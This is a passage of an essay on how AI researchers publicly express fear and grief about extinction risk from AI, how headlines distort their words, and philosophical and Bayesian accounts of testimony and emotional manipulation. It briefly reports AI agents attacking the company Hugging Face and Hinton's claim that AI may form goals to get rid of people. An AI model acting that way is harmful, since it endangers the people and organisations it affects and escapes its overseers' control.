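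Bengio objected to the BBC's headline later that year in an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, writing that he had never made that statement to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging "especially if like myself, you've built your career, your identity" around bringing something useful to society. He meant that he was changing his mind about whether his research matched his values.

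The two versions start with the same words, but Bengio's continues with career and identity, while Pringle's continues with "You could say I feel lost", which Bengio does not mention. Only the recording could settle why they differ. Both could be accurate extracts from a longer answer. Bengio may have been denying only that he felt lost *over his life's work*, or he may have forgotten the phrase. The interviewer may also have suggested the word "lost", since people sometimes say "you could say" when they accept someone else's description.

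In either version, Bengio was describing disorientation. Cholbi's link between grief and identity helps explain why this could sound like bereavement. Bengio had thought of himself as someone whose research did good, and he could no longer take that for granted. That is a real loss, though much smaller than the loss of humanity.

In the essay he described how slowly the change came. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI and understood its arguments, but he had not absorbed what they meant for his own career, and he went on feeling good about his work. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and it took him a month or two to be impressed. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

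Bengio suspected that other researchers were resisting the same conclusion for psychological reasons. People need to think well of themselves to stay motivated, and the thought that they may have helped build something terribly destructive is painful, so they are drawn to reassuring arguments. This explanation is plausible, but it can't establish who is right. A researcher may dismiss the danger for self-serving reasons and still be correct, and someone who has publicly changed his mind also has a reputation to protect. Bengio conceded that his own thinking was probably biased too.

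Bengio was plainly frightened as well. He wrote that he loved his 20-month-old grandchild very much and often thought about him, and that on some days he wished he could brush away thoughts of catastrophe. But he rejected "certainty of upcoming doom" as firmly as he rejected mockery of the risk as science fiction. He took his model of caution from a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi, who put the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%, thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sided with Szilard on what to do while remaining uncertain about what would happen, so his case for action doesn't depend on a probability anywhere near Yudkowsky's 95%.

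Bengio also told Information Age that people "still have individual and collective agency" over AI. About three years after the BBC interview, another interviewer asked him why he had been pessimistic so early. He replied that machines had mastered language before anyone was ready and that "it wasn't clear to me how we could fix the problems", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. By April 2026 he was working on a possible fix. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that training an AI was like raising a tiger cub without knowing what kind of adult it would become, and that his research focused on AI systems having goals that nobody had put in. His pessimism came partly from not seeing a remedy, and it seems to have eased once he had one to work on.

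### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to talk freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He seems to believe this excuse. In a later conversation with Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he estimated that without him AI would have arrived only a week or two later. If so, he has little reason to regret his effect on history, but he can still regret taking part, as a soldier may regret joining an invasion that would have gone ahead without him.

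Within days of his resignation, Geoffrey Hinton also spoke about his fear, appearing by video from his home at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fortune (2023) reported his warning that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us". He expected such systems to have learned how to manipulate people by reading Machiavelli and every novel ever written.

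By 2026 Hinton talked much more about what could happen and how to prevent it than about his own past. He spoke at a briefing for senators at the Capitol on September 16. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), published later that month, reported his argument that an AI system can become dangerous without a malicious user, because it may work out intermediate goals of its own that give it a reason to get rid of people. He also gave the BBC his 10% estimate that month.

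In an interview published on October 19, 2026, the Telegraph asked Hinton whether he feared the future of AI. "Yes, because I have children," he said. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, he also said that humanity would be "toast" unless developers made AI systems that really care about people. A day later, at a science festival in Tenerife, he compared the relationship he wanted between AI and people to a mother's with her child, in which the more capable one protects the weaker. Nobody knows how to build such a system reliably. Hinton's fear, like Bengio's worry about his grandchild, came from concern for his family, but both men thought people could still prevent the loss they feared.

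He also told the Guardian that autumn that he does not consider himself a "doomer", the usual nickname for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reported his demand for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, companies would have to show an independent authority good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. He cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as proof that suing companies afterward is not enough.

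Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reported more of the same interview. Hinton thought that AI could lead to a wonderful future and that humanity would learn within a decade whether it could manage the risks. He compared that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He predicted something like Chernobyl by the end of 2027, meaning an attack that causes a huge power failure or shuts down the financial system for a week. He thought people would recover and that the shock would make them pay attention. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that he was still predicting an AI "Chernobyl" when Channel 4 News interviewed him in November.

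Hinton's forecast is grim but not despairing, because he expects people to change course once they are frightened enough. That makes him more optimistic about governments than many advocates are. It is unclear whether he is right. The actual Chernobyl disaster made many people oppose nuclear power, while the attack on Hugging Face led companies to pause some of their work but did not stop the race.

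### Douglas Hofstadter

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and self-reference that drew many people into AI research. He had doubted for decades that machines would soon match human thought. In a summer 2023 podcast interview, the game designer Amy Jo Kim asked him what terrified him about recent AI.

Hofstadter replied that he had grown up with rigid computers that failed at the slightest typing error. He had believed a machine could in principle equal the human mind, but that it would take hundreds of years. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, translated between languages, and began to write poetry. He said it is "a very traumatic experience" when one's core beliefs start to collapse. He felt the whole human race would soon be "left in the dust", though he didn't know whether "soon" meant five years or twenty.

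Extinction was only part of his fear. He said it was "not clear" whether AI systems would destroy humanity, though he found it conceivable. Even if they did not, he said, humans would become a very small phenomenon compared with something as incomprehensible to them as people are to cockroaches. When Kim called this an interesting thought, he replied that it was terrifying, that he hated it, and that he thought about it every day, practically all the time. He said it depressed him in a way nothing had for a very long time.

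Hofstadter's account comes much closer to grief than Bengio's or Hinton's. He treated extinction as uncertain, so in Gordon's terms he feared it. But he described the collapse of his beliefs as already happening. He had loved the human mind for its depth, and he no longer believed that depth was beyond machines. A person can grieve for that loss even if nobody dies. He asked for nothing in that part of the interview, perhaps because no law could restore his old view of the mind.

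A listener could agree with his estimate of what AI can do without sharing his grief. Many people have never thought that human dignity depends on being the cleverest thing on the planet. They would lose less if something else turned out to be cleverer, though they might be just as afraid of dying.

### Jacob Coxon and the people who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in seven posts on the evening of September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He had moved to safety research a week earlier, but he still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom". He left two months before his shares would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quoted him on the competition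 between the companies: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

The thread contains more accusation than sorrow. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability himself. He insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and explained why people who felt it kept working on AI. He thought many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that no one else would act responsibly.

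In the sixth post Coxon wrote, "I am optimistic about the potential for coordination." He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American companies to agree to slow down. He was less confident about preventing a global race, which might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In the last post he urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway". Coxon felt dread but argued against fatalism, and his appeal to former colleagues suggests he had not given up on humanity.

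Hubinger replied within hours in a post that Zeteo reproduced, describing what he and his colleagues believed without asking for anything. He put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. He also admitted that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He attached no condition to his estimate, although the Free Press Journal presented it as the risk without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown between companies.

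Samuel Marks, who works on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, also agreed. TechCentral.ie quoted him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026), he said developers continue because of a mixture of commercial incentives and the belief that they are competing with less responsible people. He added that nobody can simply program models to behave as intended, and that they often misbehave seriously. Marks was describing other people's worry, which he was well placed to observe, but his claim about seniority was an impression. He cited no survey to support it and gave no probability.

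Other employees were more emotional. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" but said he did not know what probability he would give literal extinction. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to the Free Press Journal. Later that month, a former Google DeepMind employee came closer to despair, writing that there might not be enough time left to avoid everyone's death.

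Some people in power took up the demand for action. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already preparing a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, cited the warnings in support of it, and Representative Greg Casar called for hearings. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) reported that Dario Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a three-step proposal for slowing the industry, which paddo saw as a plan to keep building. Amodei and Coxon both thought the danger was real, but they disagreed about what companies should do about it.

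### How a feeling becomes a headline

Researchers who talk about their feelings have often been asked to. Kim asked Hofstadter what terrified him, and the Telegraph asked Hinton whether he was afraid. These questions are reasonable, since a listener may want to know whether someone who predicts catastrophe really believes it. But when a researcher talks about regulation for an hour and his children for a minute, the minute about his children is easier to quote. A researcher who declines to answer may seem cold or insincere, so it is hard to avoid giving reporters such a quote.

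The choice of whom to interview matters as much. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall covered Coxon's resignation by interviewing computer security professionals. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, would not predict the future. He said the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. The article gave readers something to do about rogue agents, although Dinaburg conceded that alignment looked much harder than his own work.

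Shortening an interview can remove a speaker's caution or exaggerate the emotion, as coverage of Bengio shows. LBC's *‘I feel lost’* (2023) removed "You could say" from the quotation in its headline, which turned a tentative description into a plain confession. Pringle's headline had Bengio saying he "has regrets", although none of the words she quoted from him mentioned regret. A newsletter item, *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, introduced him as "another" pioneer who had expressed regret. Bengio had found his situation emotionally challenging, but Landymore's later article, *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, portrayed him as tormented.

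The reports of regret had some basis. Landymore reported that Bengio would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop, and in his own essay Bengio called himself "short-sighted" for ignoring how people might misuse his work. But the reports exaggerated his regret by making it the main story. The word "another" suggests that one reason was Hinton's resignation, which had made news only four weeks earlier. Editors already had a story about a remorseful inventor, and Bengio fitted it well enough. Pringle even began by saying that all three winners of the Turing Award were now warning the industry, although later in the article LeCun rejected any call to slow research.

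Headlines had also simplified Hinton's own regret. He had said that *a part of him* regretted his life's work and, separately, that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from misusing AI. The headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) dropped "a part" and joined the two statements with "because". The newsletter item *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* kept "part of him" in its summary and mentioned that he thought Google had acted responsibly, but its title left out both.

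Shortening does not always have this effect. In 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". Tom's Guide cut the first four words from its headline, which made a tentative remark sound definite. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* quoted the whole sentence. IBTimes UK capitalised "toast" in its headline but kept the word "unless". Including a condition takes only a few words, and it tells readers whether Hinton was predicting their deaths or asking for a different kind of AI.

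Coxon at first published his own words without editors, but readers then selected which of them to repost. Axios reported over 110 million views on September 9, the day after he posted. On September 10 an Associated Press story in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), stated that the posts had reached more than 100 million *people*. That is a much stronger claim, because one person can view a post several times. In the same week, Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* gave 164.8 million views. By September 13 paddo's count was 169 million, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. If the counts are comparable, about two-thirds of those views had come by the end of the first full day.

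When Zeteo collected the posts on September 10, Coxon's third post, about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, had 24.1 million views, and Hubinger's reply to it had 40.2 million. Wolfe's post, in which he admitted that he didn't know his own probability, had about 506,000, roughly one-eightieth as many as Hubinger's. Far more people saw Hubinger's number than Wolfe's admission of ignorance, but these figures don't prove that people prefer a number, because Hubinger posted earlier and holds a more prominent job.

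Most of Coxon's audience probably never saw his optimism. If only about a fifth as many people saw the third post as saw the first, even fewer probably reached the sixth, where he wrote that he was hopeful about coordination. A writer at Tom's Guide got a text from their mother that week asking, "Why would that researcher say that?" Coxon's explanation began in the second post, so anyone who had seen only the first would have missed it.

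## When a show of despair informs and when it presses

When a researcher weeps while describing how AI might end humanity, viewers learn that she is frightened. Many will also think extinction more likely than they did before, and they may be partly right to, because her feelings are some evidence. But her feelings can also put emotional pressure on viewers, moving them further than the reasons she has given would. Listeners can start to distinguish the two effects by using philosophers' accounts of what people do when they give their word and what manipulators do wrong.

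### Giving one's word

Testimony means telling others what one believes so that they can take one's word for it. Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that testimony gives a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence, because the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the difference. If a man gets up from the couch and heads for the fridge, obviously after another beer, his friend has evidence that there is some in the fridge. If the man says there is beer in the fridge, he also takes responsibility for that being true, and his friend can complain if there is none.

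Viewers can draw conclusions from someone's crying, as they can from someone's walking to the fridge, but the person crying has not vouched for anything. Petroff's *Understanding that We're Getting Told* describes a similar contrast that Moran drew using the film *Blow-Up*. A photographer finds what looks like a corpse in one of his pictures, and the picture is evidence whatever he meant by taking it. If he had drawn the corpse instead, his friends would have had to rely on him. Tears that a researcher could not hold back are evidence in the same way as the photograph, but people who hear the researcher say "I believe we are going to die" have to rely on the researcher, as the friends would with the drawing.

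Moran also thinks that evidence loses its value once people learn that somebody planted it, as with a footprint left for a detective to find. A staged sob would be this kind of evidence. The reviewer objected that whether evidence loses its value depends on why the person planted it. A researcher may let a camera crew film her on a bad day because she thinks the public should know how frightened people like her are. She produced the evidence on purpose, but it is still good evidence if the bad day is real.

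Moran distinguishes between believing what one says and having the good reasons one claims to have. A speaker can have either without the other, as when a lawyer has an excellent case but doesn't believe it. Tears can show only that a speaker believes in the danger, but people who rely on her forecast also need her to have good reasons for it.

Listeners' right to complain about a wrong prediction is of little use when the subject is extinction. If the prediction comes true, nobody will be left to complain, and a speaker who gave no date can always say that extinction is still coming. Survival would not refute even a dated estimate such as Hubinger's, of more than 10% within a decade, because survival is the more likely outcome under that estimate. Listeners can complain only about the speaker's reasons, which they can do now. An advocate who wants people to take her word about extinction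 should therefore be unusually willing to explain her reasons.

Petroff objects to Moran that listeners often need evidence about a speaker before they can tell what she is doing with her words. If Mary comes in covered in snow and says it is a beautiful day, people see the snow and conclude that she is joking. Mourning language often leaves the same doubt. Someone who says goodbye to humanity at a winter gathering may be predicting its death, performing a ritual, or both. In another of Petroff's examples, Mary tells a classmate that she has a criticism of an article. He thinks women are irrational, so he assumes she is confused and explains the article to her. A weeping scientist runs a similar risk, because people who think worried researchers are hysterical will take her warning as a symptom and never consider whether it is true.

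### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle compared manipulation to adjusting another person's psychological levers. Belief, desire and emotion each have a lever with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

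In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to feel sad, but Paul, who secretly dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her. In another, Jill is worried about layoffs at work. While she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up her job, hoping that she will be too anxious to argue. An advocate would be acting like Paul if she tried to make people grieve when she thought the facts called only for fear. She would be acting like Jack if she reminded her group that their children might die and then immediately asked them to elect her treasurer.

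Noggle thinks emotional appeals can be legitimate, and counts it as moral persuasion when someone describes starving children in Rwanda vividly so that a listener feels sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody in that example doubts that the children are starving. A vivid description of a child killed by AI may also make the listener care, but it may make such a death seem more likely without providing any evidence that it is.

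Noggle judges manipulation by the speaker's own standards for what other people should believe and feel. A person lies by asserting what she thinks is false, whether or not it is, and he wanted manipulation to work the same way, partly so that people can always tell whether they are doing it. On this view, an advocate who is sure that everyone will die, and who thinks despair is the proper response, does not manipulate anyone by spreading it, even if she is wrong. Noggle accepted the same result for a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, whom he considered guilty of racism but not of manipulation.

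Noggle's account also makes it hard to accuse a stranger of manipulation. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To tell whether Smith manipulated him, an observer would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle concluded that people should mostly examine their own intentions.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk objected that many manipulators don't intend to lead anyone astray. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He just wants her to eat, and need not be trying to give her a false belief or a misplaced fear. Similarly, an advocate might cry at her brother until he signs a petition. She thinks her grief is fitting and would be glad if he shared it, but he signs only to make her stop.

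Noggle acknowledged this problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he revised in March 2026. He has more recently proposed that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake. That fits the brother if he signs while thinking he shouldn't. But he may sensibly decide that a peaceful evening is worth a signature. He has then made no mistake, and something still seems wrong with how his sister got the signature.

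Klenk himself thinks manipulators are negligent, in that they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A sincere advocate can be negligent in this way, for example if she picks the clip in which she cries because it will get more views. Someone who breaks down in an interview has not chosen a method, so the charge does not seem to apply to her. Klenk's standard is more useful here than Noggle's because most people who mourn humanity in public appear to mean it, and Noggle's would excuse nearly all of them.

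### What grief is evidence of

An example with invented numbers shows how much a listener can learn from a display of grief. Suppose the listener starts by giving doom a 10% chance. The speaker has studied the subject, but her judgment is far from perfect. She has a 60% chance of believing in doom if it is coming and a 30% chance if it is not. If she believes in it, she has a 30% chance of showing grief in public, compared with 3% if she does not, since she might be acting or upset about something else.

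Before seeing anything, the listener should think there is a 33% chance that the speaker believes in doom (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3). Then the speaker shows grief:

P(she believes it | grief) = (0.33 × 0.3) / (0.33 × 0.3 + 0.67 × 0.03) ≈ 0.83

To find out what the grief says about doom itself, the listener has to go through the speaker's belief. If doom is coming, the probability of grief is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.192. If it is not, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.111. So:

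P(doom | grief) = (0.1 × 0.192) / (0.1 × 0.192 + 0.9 × 0.111) ≈ 0.16

| What the listener learns | Chance that the speaker believes in doom | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 10% |
| She shows grief | 83% | 16% |
| She shows no grief | 26% | 9% |
| She certainly believes it | 100% | 18% |

The listener learns a great deal about the speaker from the display, but rather little about AI. Crying harder would hardly change this. Even if it removed all doubt about what she believes, the listener's estimate of the chance of doom would rise only to 18%, because she would quite often believe in doom when it was not coming. If she were a better forecaster, who believed in doom with probability only 0.06 when it was not coming, learning for certain that she believed it would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 53%. The listener cannot tell from her tears which kind of forecaster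 she is.

These numbers also give a rough measure of emotional pressure. The grief in the example justifies raising the estimated chance of doom by about 6 percentage points. If a viewer who has heard no argument comes away thinking that doom is as likely as not, the rest of the increase came from emotional pressure.

Several mourners are stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. If five such speakers all showed grief, the listener should raise her estimate to about 63%. But suppose the speakers all belong to one circle and share a single opinion, so that either all of them believe in doom or none does. After the first mourner, she already has a good idea of what the circle believes, so a second raises her estimate only from 16.1% to 17.9%, and no number of further mourners can raise it past 18.2%.

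Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all worked at Anthropic in the summer of 2026, and they had presumably heard many of the same arguments from the same people. Some staff may also have joined Anthropic because they were already afraid and it was known for its concern about safety. The agreement of these three is some evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement among three researchers who had never met. In a close group, grief may even become the expected way to talk, and then people who are not convinced will show it too.

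### Checking for pressure

An advocate tells a school assembly that she puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and then reads a farewell to the class of 2040. By her own figure, those children will probably grow up. Either she believes the chance is higher than she said, or she is trying to make the pupils feel something she knows the facts don't support, which is manipulation even by Noggle's lenient standard. The feeling a speaker displays should match the stated probability, more in kind than in strength, since a 10% chance of everyone's death justifies a lot of fear. Speakers don't have to display any feeling, so Yudkowsky is not being inconsistent when he puts the chance above 95% and avoids drama.

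Listeners should also be able to tell whether a prediction of extinction is conditional. Suppose one person outside a parliament says that the companies will kill everyone if the government does nothing, and another reads out humanity's obituary. If the government acts and everyone lives, the first speaker's warning was still accurate, but the second has to explain why she presented extinction as certain. She may say that she obviously meant "unless you act", but then she left out that condition while she was frightening people and added it only when they complained.

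People are reluctant to question someone in mourning, so an advocate who talks like a mourner can discourage questions without intending to. Suppose a man asks his sister how she arrived at her 70% estimate of extinction risk, and she replies in tears that he clearly doesn't care what happens to his nieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar medical case, from a 1986 book on informed consent, in which a patient agrees to take a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. The sister wants her brother to take her word for the figure, but she has made it painful for him to ask for her reasons. In Moran's terms, she has taken away the right of complaint that gave her word its value. She could have cried and still let him disagree, for example by handing him an article and asking him to show her where it went wrong.

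Another question is whether the speaker would show the same feeling in private, which usually only she can answer. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposed that persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to emotions they do not share. A campaigner who weeps on stage but jokes before and after should at least ask whether she feels what she shows. She may be sincere, since the occasion can bring out the feeling, just as people often cry at a funeral but not at breakfast the next day.

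She may also know that she is acting and think that the stakes excuse it. Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is. But on a common view, honest means are still better if they would work. Faked grief also makes it harder for advocates who are really distressed to convince people. If the chance that an unconvinced speaker shows grief rises from 0.03 to 0.15 in the example, a display raises the listener's estimate from 10% to only 12%, instead of to 16%.

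The most useful check is to take the grief away and see whether an argument is left. Hofstadter told his interviewer that he was terrified, but he also explained that programs were doing things he had expected to take hundreds of years. Someone unmoved by his terror can still consider that. If an insider says only that she worked at one of the companies and can't sleep, her listeners learn only that she is frightened, and they should give that about as much weight as they would give her opinion. Sometimes that is a lot, as when a structural engineer runs out of a building without stopping to explain. But people can check an engineer's record against buildings that stood or fell, and forecasts of extinction have no such record.

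### Whether gloomy views need a higher standard

In the exchange about Yudkowsky's 2022 post, Bensinger argued against holding pessimists to a stricter rule than optimists. High and low estimates of doom are both factual claims, he wrote, and an ideal reasoner would be as suspicious of an optimist as of a pessimist. He also worried that a stricter rule for pessimists would make people with alarming views keep quiet. The public would then hear mainly from optimists and could easily mistake their views for the whole range of opinion.

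The person he was answering replied that nobody had asked for a stricter rule. The complaint was that Yudkowsky had announced a very extreme estimate without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind. MIRI had published a series of dialogues on the subject, but the same reader had already complained that they were so long and complicated that Scott Alexander had bothered to summarize only one. Bensinger had answered that he thought it best to publish too much and rely on later discussion and summaries to help people without time to read it all. An explanation that hardly anyone can get through is better than none, but it does not let ordinary listeners judge the claim for themselves.

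A gloomy claim can cause suffering even if it is false, which is one argument for holding such claims to a higher standard of evidence. But false comfort can do worse harm. If a ferry captain wrongly tells his passengers that they don't need life jackets, some of them may drown. The risk of distress is a good reason to take care over how and to whom one says something frightening, but Bensinger seems to be right that it isn't a reason to demand more evidence.

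Equal standards do not mean that every estimate needs the same amount of evidence. Suppose that someone starts at 10%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. To reach 95%, she needs evidence that multiplies the odds of doom by 171. To fall to 1%, she needs evidence that divides them by only 11. So a person who claims near-certainty has more to prove than an ordinary optimist. This is because she has moved further from the starting point, and it has nothing to do with gloom. An optimist who puts the risk at 1 in 1,540 has moved equally far in the other direction and owes people just as much of an explanation. (Somebody who starts at 50% will get different figures.)

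People can also ask whether a pessimist's estimate ever improves. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to Bensinger, Soares later gave humanity a double-digit chance of success because he was impressed by the cooperation he saw around a conference in Puerto Rico. He lowered his estimate again when politics got worse and he decided some people he had met there were less capable than he had thought. Soares may have been wrong each time, but he was responding to events. A forecast that stayed equally bleak whatever happened would more likely reflect the forecaster's temperament.

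### Whether calm phrasing misleads

If Coxon is right that senior people in the industry sound calmer in the press than in private, they have not obviously misled anyone. In the invented example, a listener who sees a composed speaker should lower her estimate of doom only from 10% to 9%, because most people who believe in doom don't cry about it in public either. Doctors often give patients terrible news in a calm voice, which helps them think.

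A frightened person can also say things in private that she would not stand behind. Moran distinguishes giving one's word from expressing what is on one's mind, and a researcher who tells a friend over a drink that everyone is going to die may be doing only the second. Coxon did not name the people he had heard, so they cannot easily explain what they meant.

His charge is stronger when it concerns what people leave out. TechCentral.ie reported that Anthropic responded to the warnings by stressing that its models had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That could be true even if every company's safeguards were inadequate, and it doesn't address Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. One of Noggle's examples of manipulation is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes to its administrators.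 A company that intentionally left out its safety staff's fears would be doing something similar, even if its language was polite.

Even a calm and complete answer can confuse people if they mistake a researcher's admission of how little she knows for a measured failure rate. Axios noted that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside hear a risk they would never accept from an airplane or a drug. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

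The wording of a risk also matters. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A speaker has to word the risk somehow, but people can still object to the wording she chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but a man is still not entitled to push his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. An executive who always says "90% safe" and an advocate who always says "10% dead" could each give both figures.

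The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a readiness to influence others too much or in the wrong ways. She places it opposite the vice of holding back, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. A senior researcher who privately expects a catastrophe but publicly talks only about responsible innovation is like that host. She needs to say what she thinks the risk is, but she can do that calmly.

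### Whether the warnings are marketing or a myth

After Coxon's resignation, many people suspected that the warnings were a sales technique, since a product that could destroy humanity must be very powerful. Axios reported that people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the industry had imposed the story of extinction on the public by building on old tales about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. He thought the companies had been so successful that they now seemed to believe the myth themselves.

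These charges change different numbers in the invented example. If the warnings are marketing, speakers show fear without believing in doom, so the 0.03 is too low. If they are a myth, speakers do believe in doom, but would believe in it whether or not it was true, so the 0.3 is too low. If that number should be 0.55, even a listener who is certain that a speaker believes in doom should raise their own estimate of doom only from 10% to 10.8%.

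The evidence does not fit the marketing charge well. Coxon denied it, and he gave up his shares by leaving when he did. Axios observed that Hinton, Musk and Dario Amodei had been giving similar estimates for years, so nobody invented them for the share sale. Anthropic officially responded by reassuring people about its safeguards, whereas a company using fear as marketing would presumably have repeated the warning. However, Hubinger still worked there, and a sincere statement can also be good for business.

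Companies may gain influence over regulation too. The columnist at TechCentral.ie noted that firms calling for international coordination on AI were often also pushing for a huge expansion of data centers. A couple of weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives had attended a meeting of technology ministers where the US government encouraged other countries to leave AI largely unregulated. The columnist suggested a cynical way to reconcile the two positions, with governments coordinating on an agreement to do very little. This is a good reason to look closely at the rules that frightened executives ask for, though it doesn't show that they are faking their fear.

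Ball's charge is harder to answer, because sincerity is no defense against it. Giving up shares shows that Coxon believed what he said, but people have given up more than that for false beliefs. Ball also complained that journalists showed remarkably little interest in where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He is right that someone can be very good at training models without being better than anyone else at predicting the end of the world. The linguist Emily Bender made a related complaint about whom the news coverage treated as experts.

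But the industry cannot have created the story alone. Ball himself mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, and neither man made his living by selling AI. The AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers outside the leading companies are worried too. Ball could reply that academics grew up with the same films and read the same news. That may be true, and if so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, like agreement among colleagues in one circle.

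Ball thinks the real answer to the warnings concerns their framing rather than the probabilities. But explaining why people believe something cannot show that it is false. If he is right about where the fear comes from, listeners should give little weight to insiders' fear, but the arguments about alignment are as good or bad as before. A listener in the example who accepts everything he says about the myth should return to roughly her original 10%, and would need another argument to go lower.

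## What despairing messages do to belief and action

A warning can be honest and well argued and still make people less willing to act. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, cancer and road accidents. Much less research deals with warnings about AI, so most of the evidence comes from health and climate campaigns.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

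The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, describes how people respond to frightening messages. A listener first judges how bad the threatened harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect her, she stops paying attention. If it frightens her, she then judges efficacy, which is whether an available action would work and whether she can take it. She needs to believe both things about the same action. A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents lung cancer but doubt that she can quit, and she may be sure that she can switch to a lighter brand but doubt that it would help.

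If the listener's sense of efficacy is high, she tries to control the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives looking for information and planning to get vaccinated as examples. If her sense of efficacy is low, she is just as frightened but sees no way to make herself safer, so she tries to control the fear instead. She may avoid the subject, play down the danger or reject the message.

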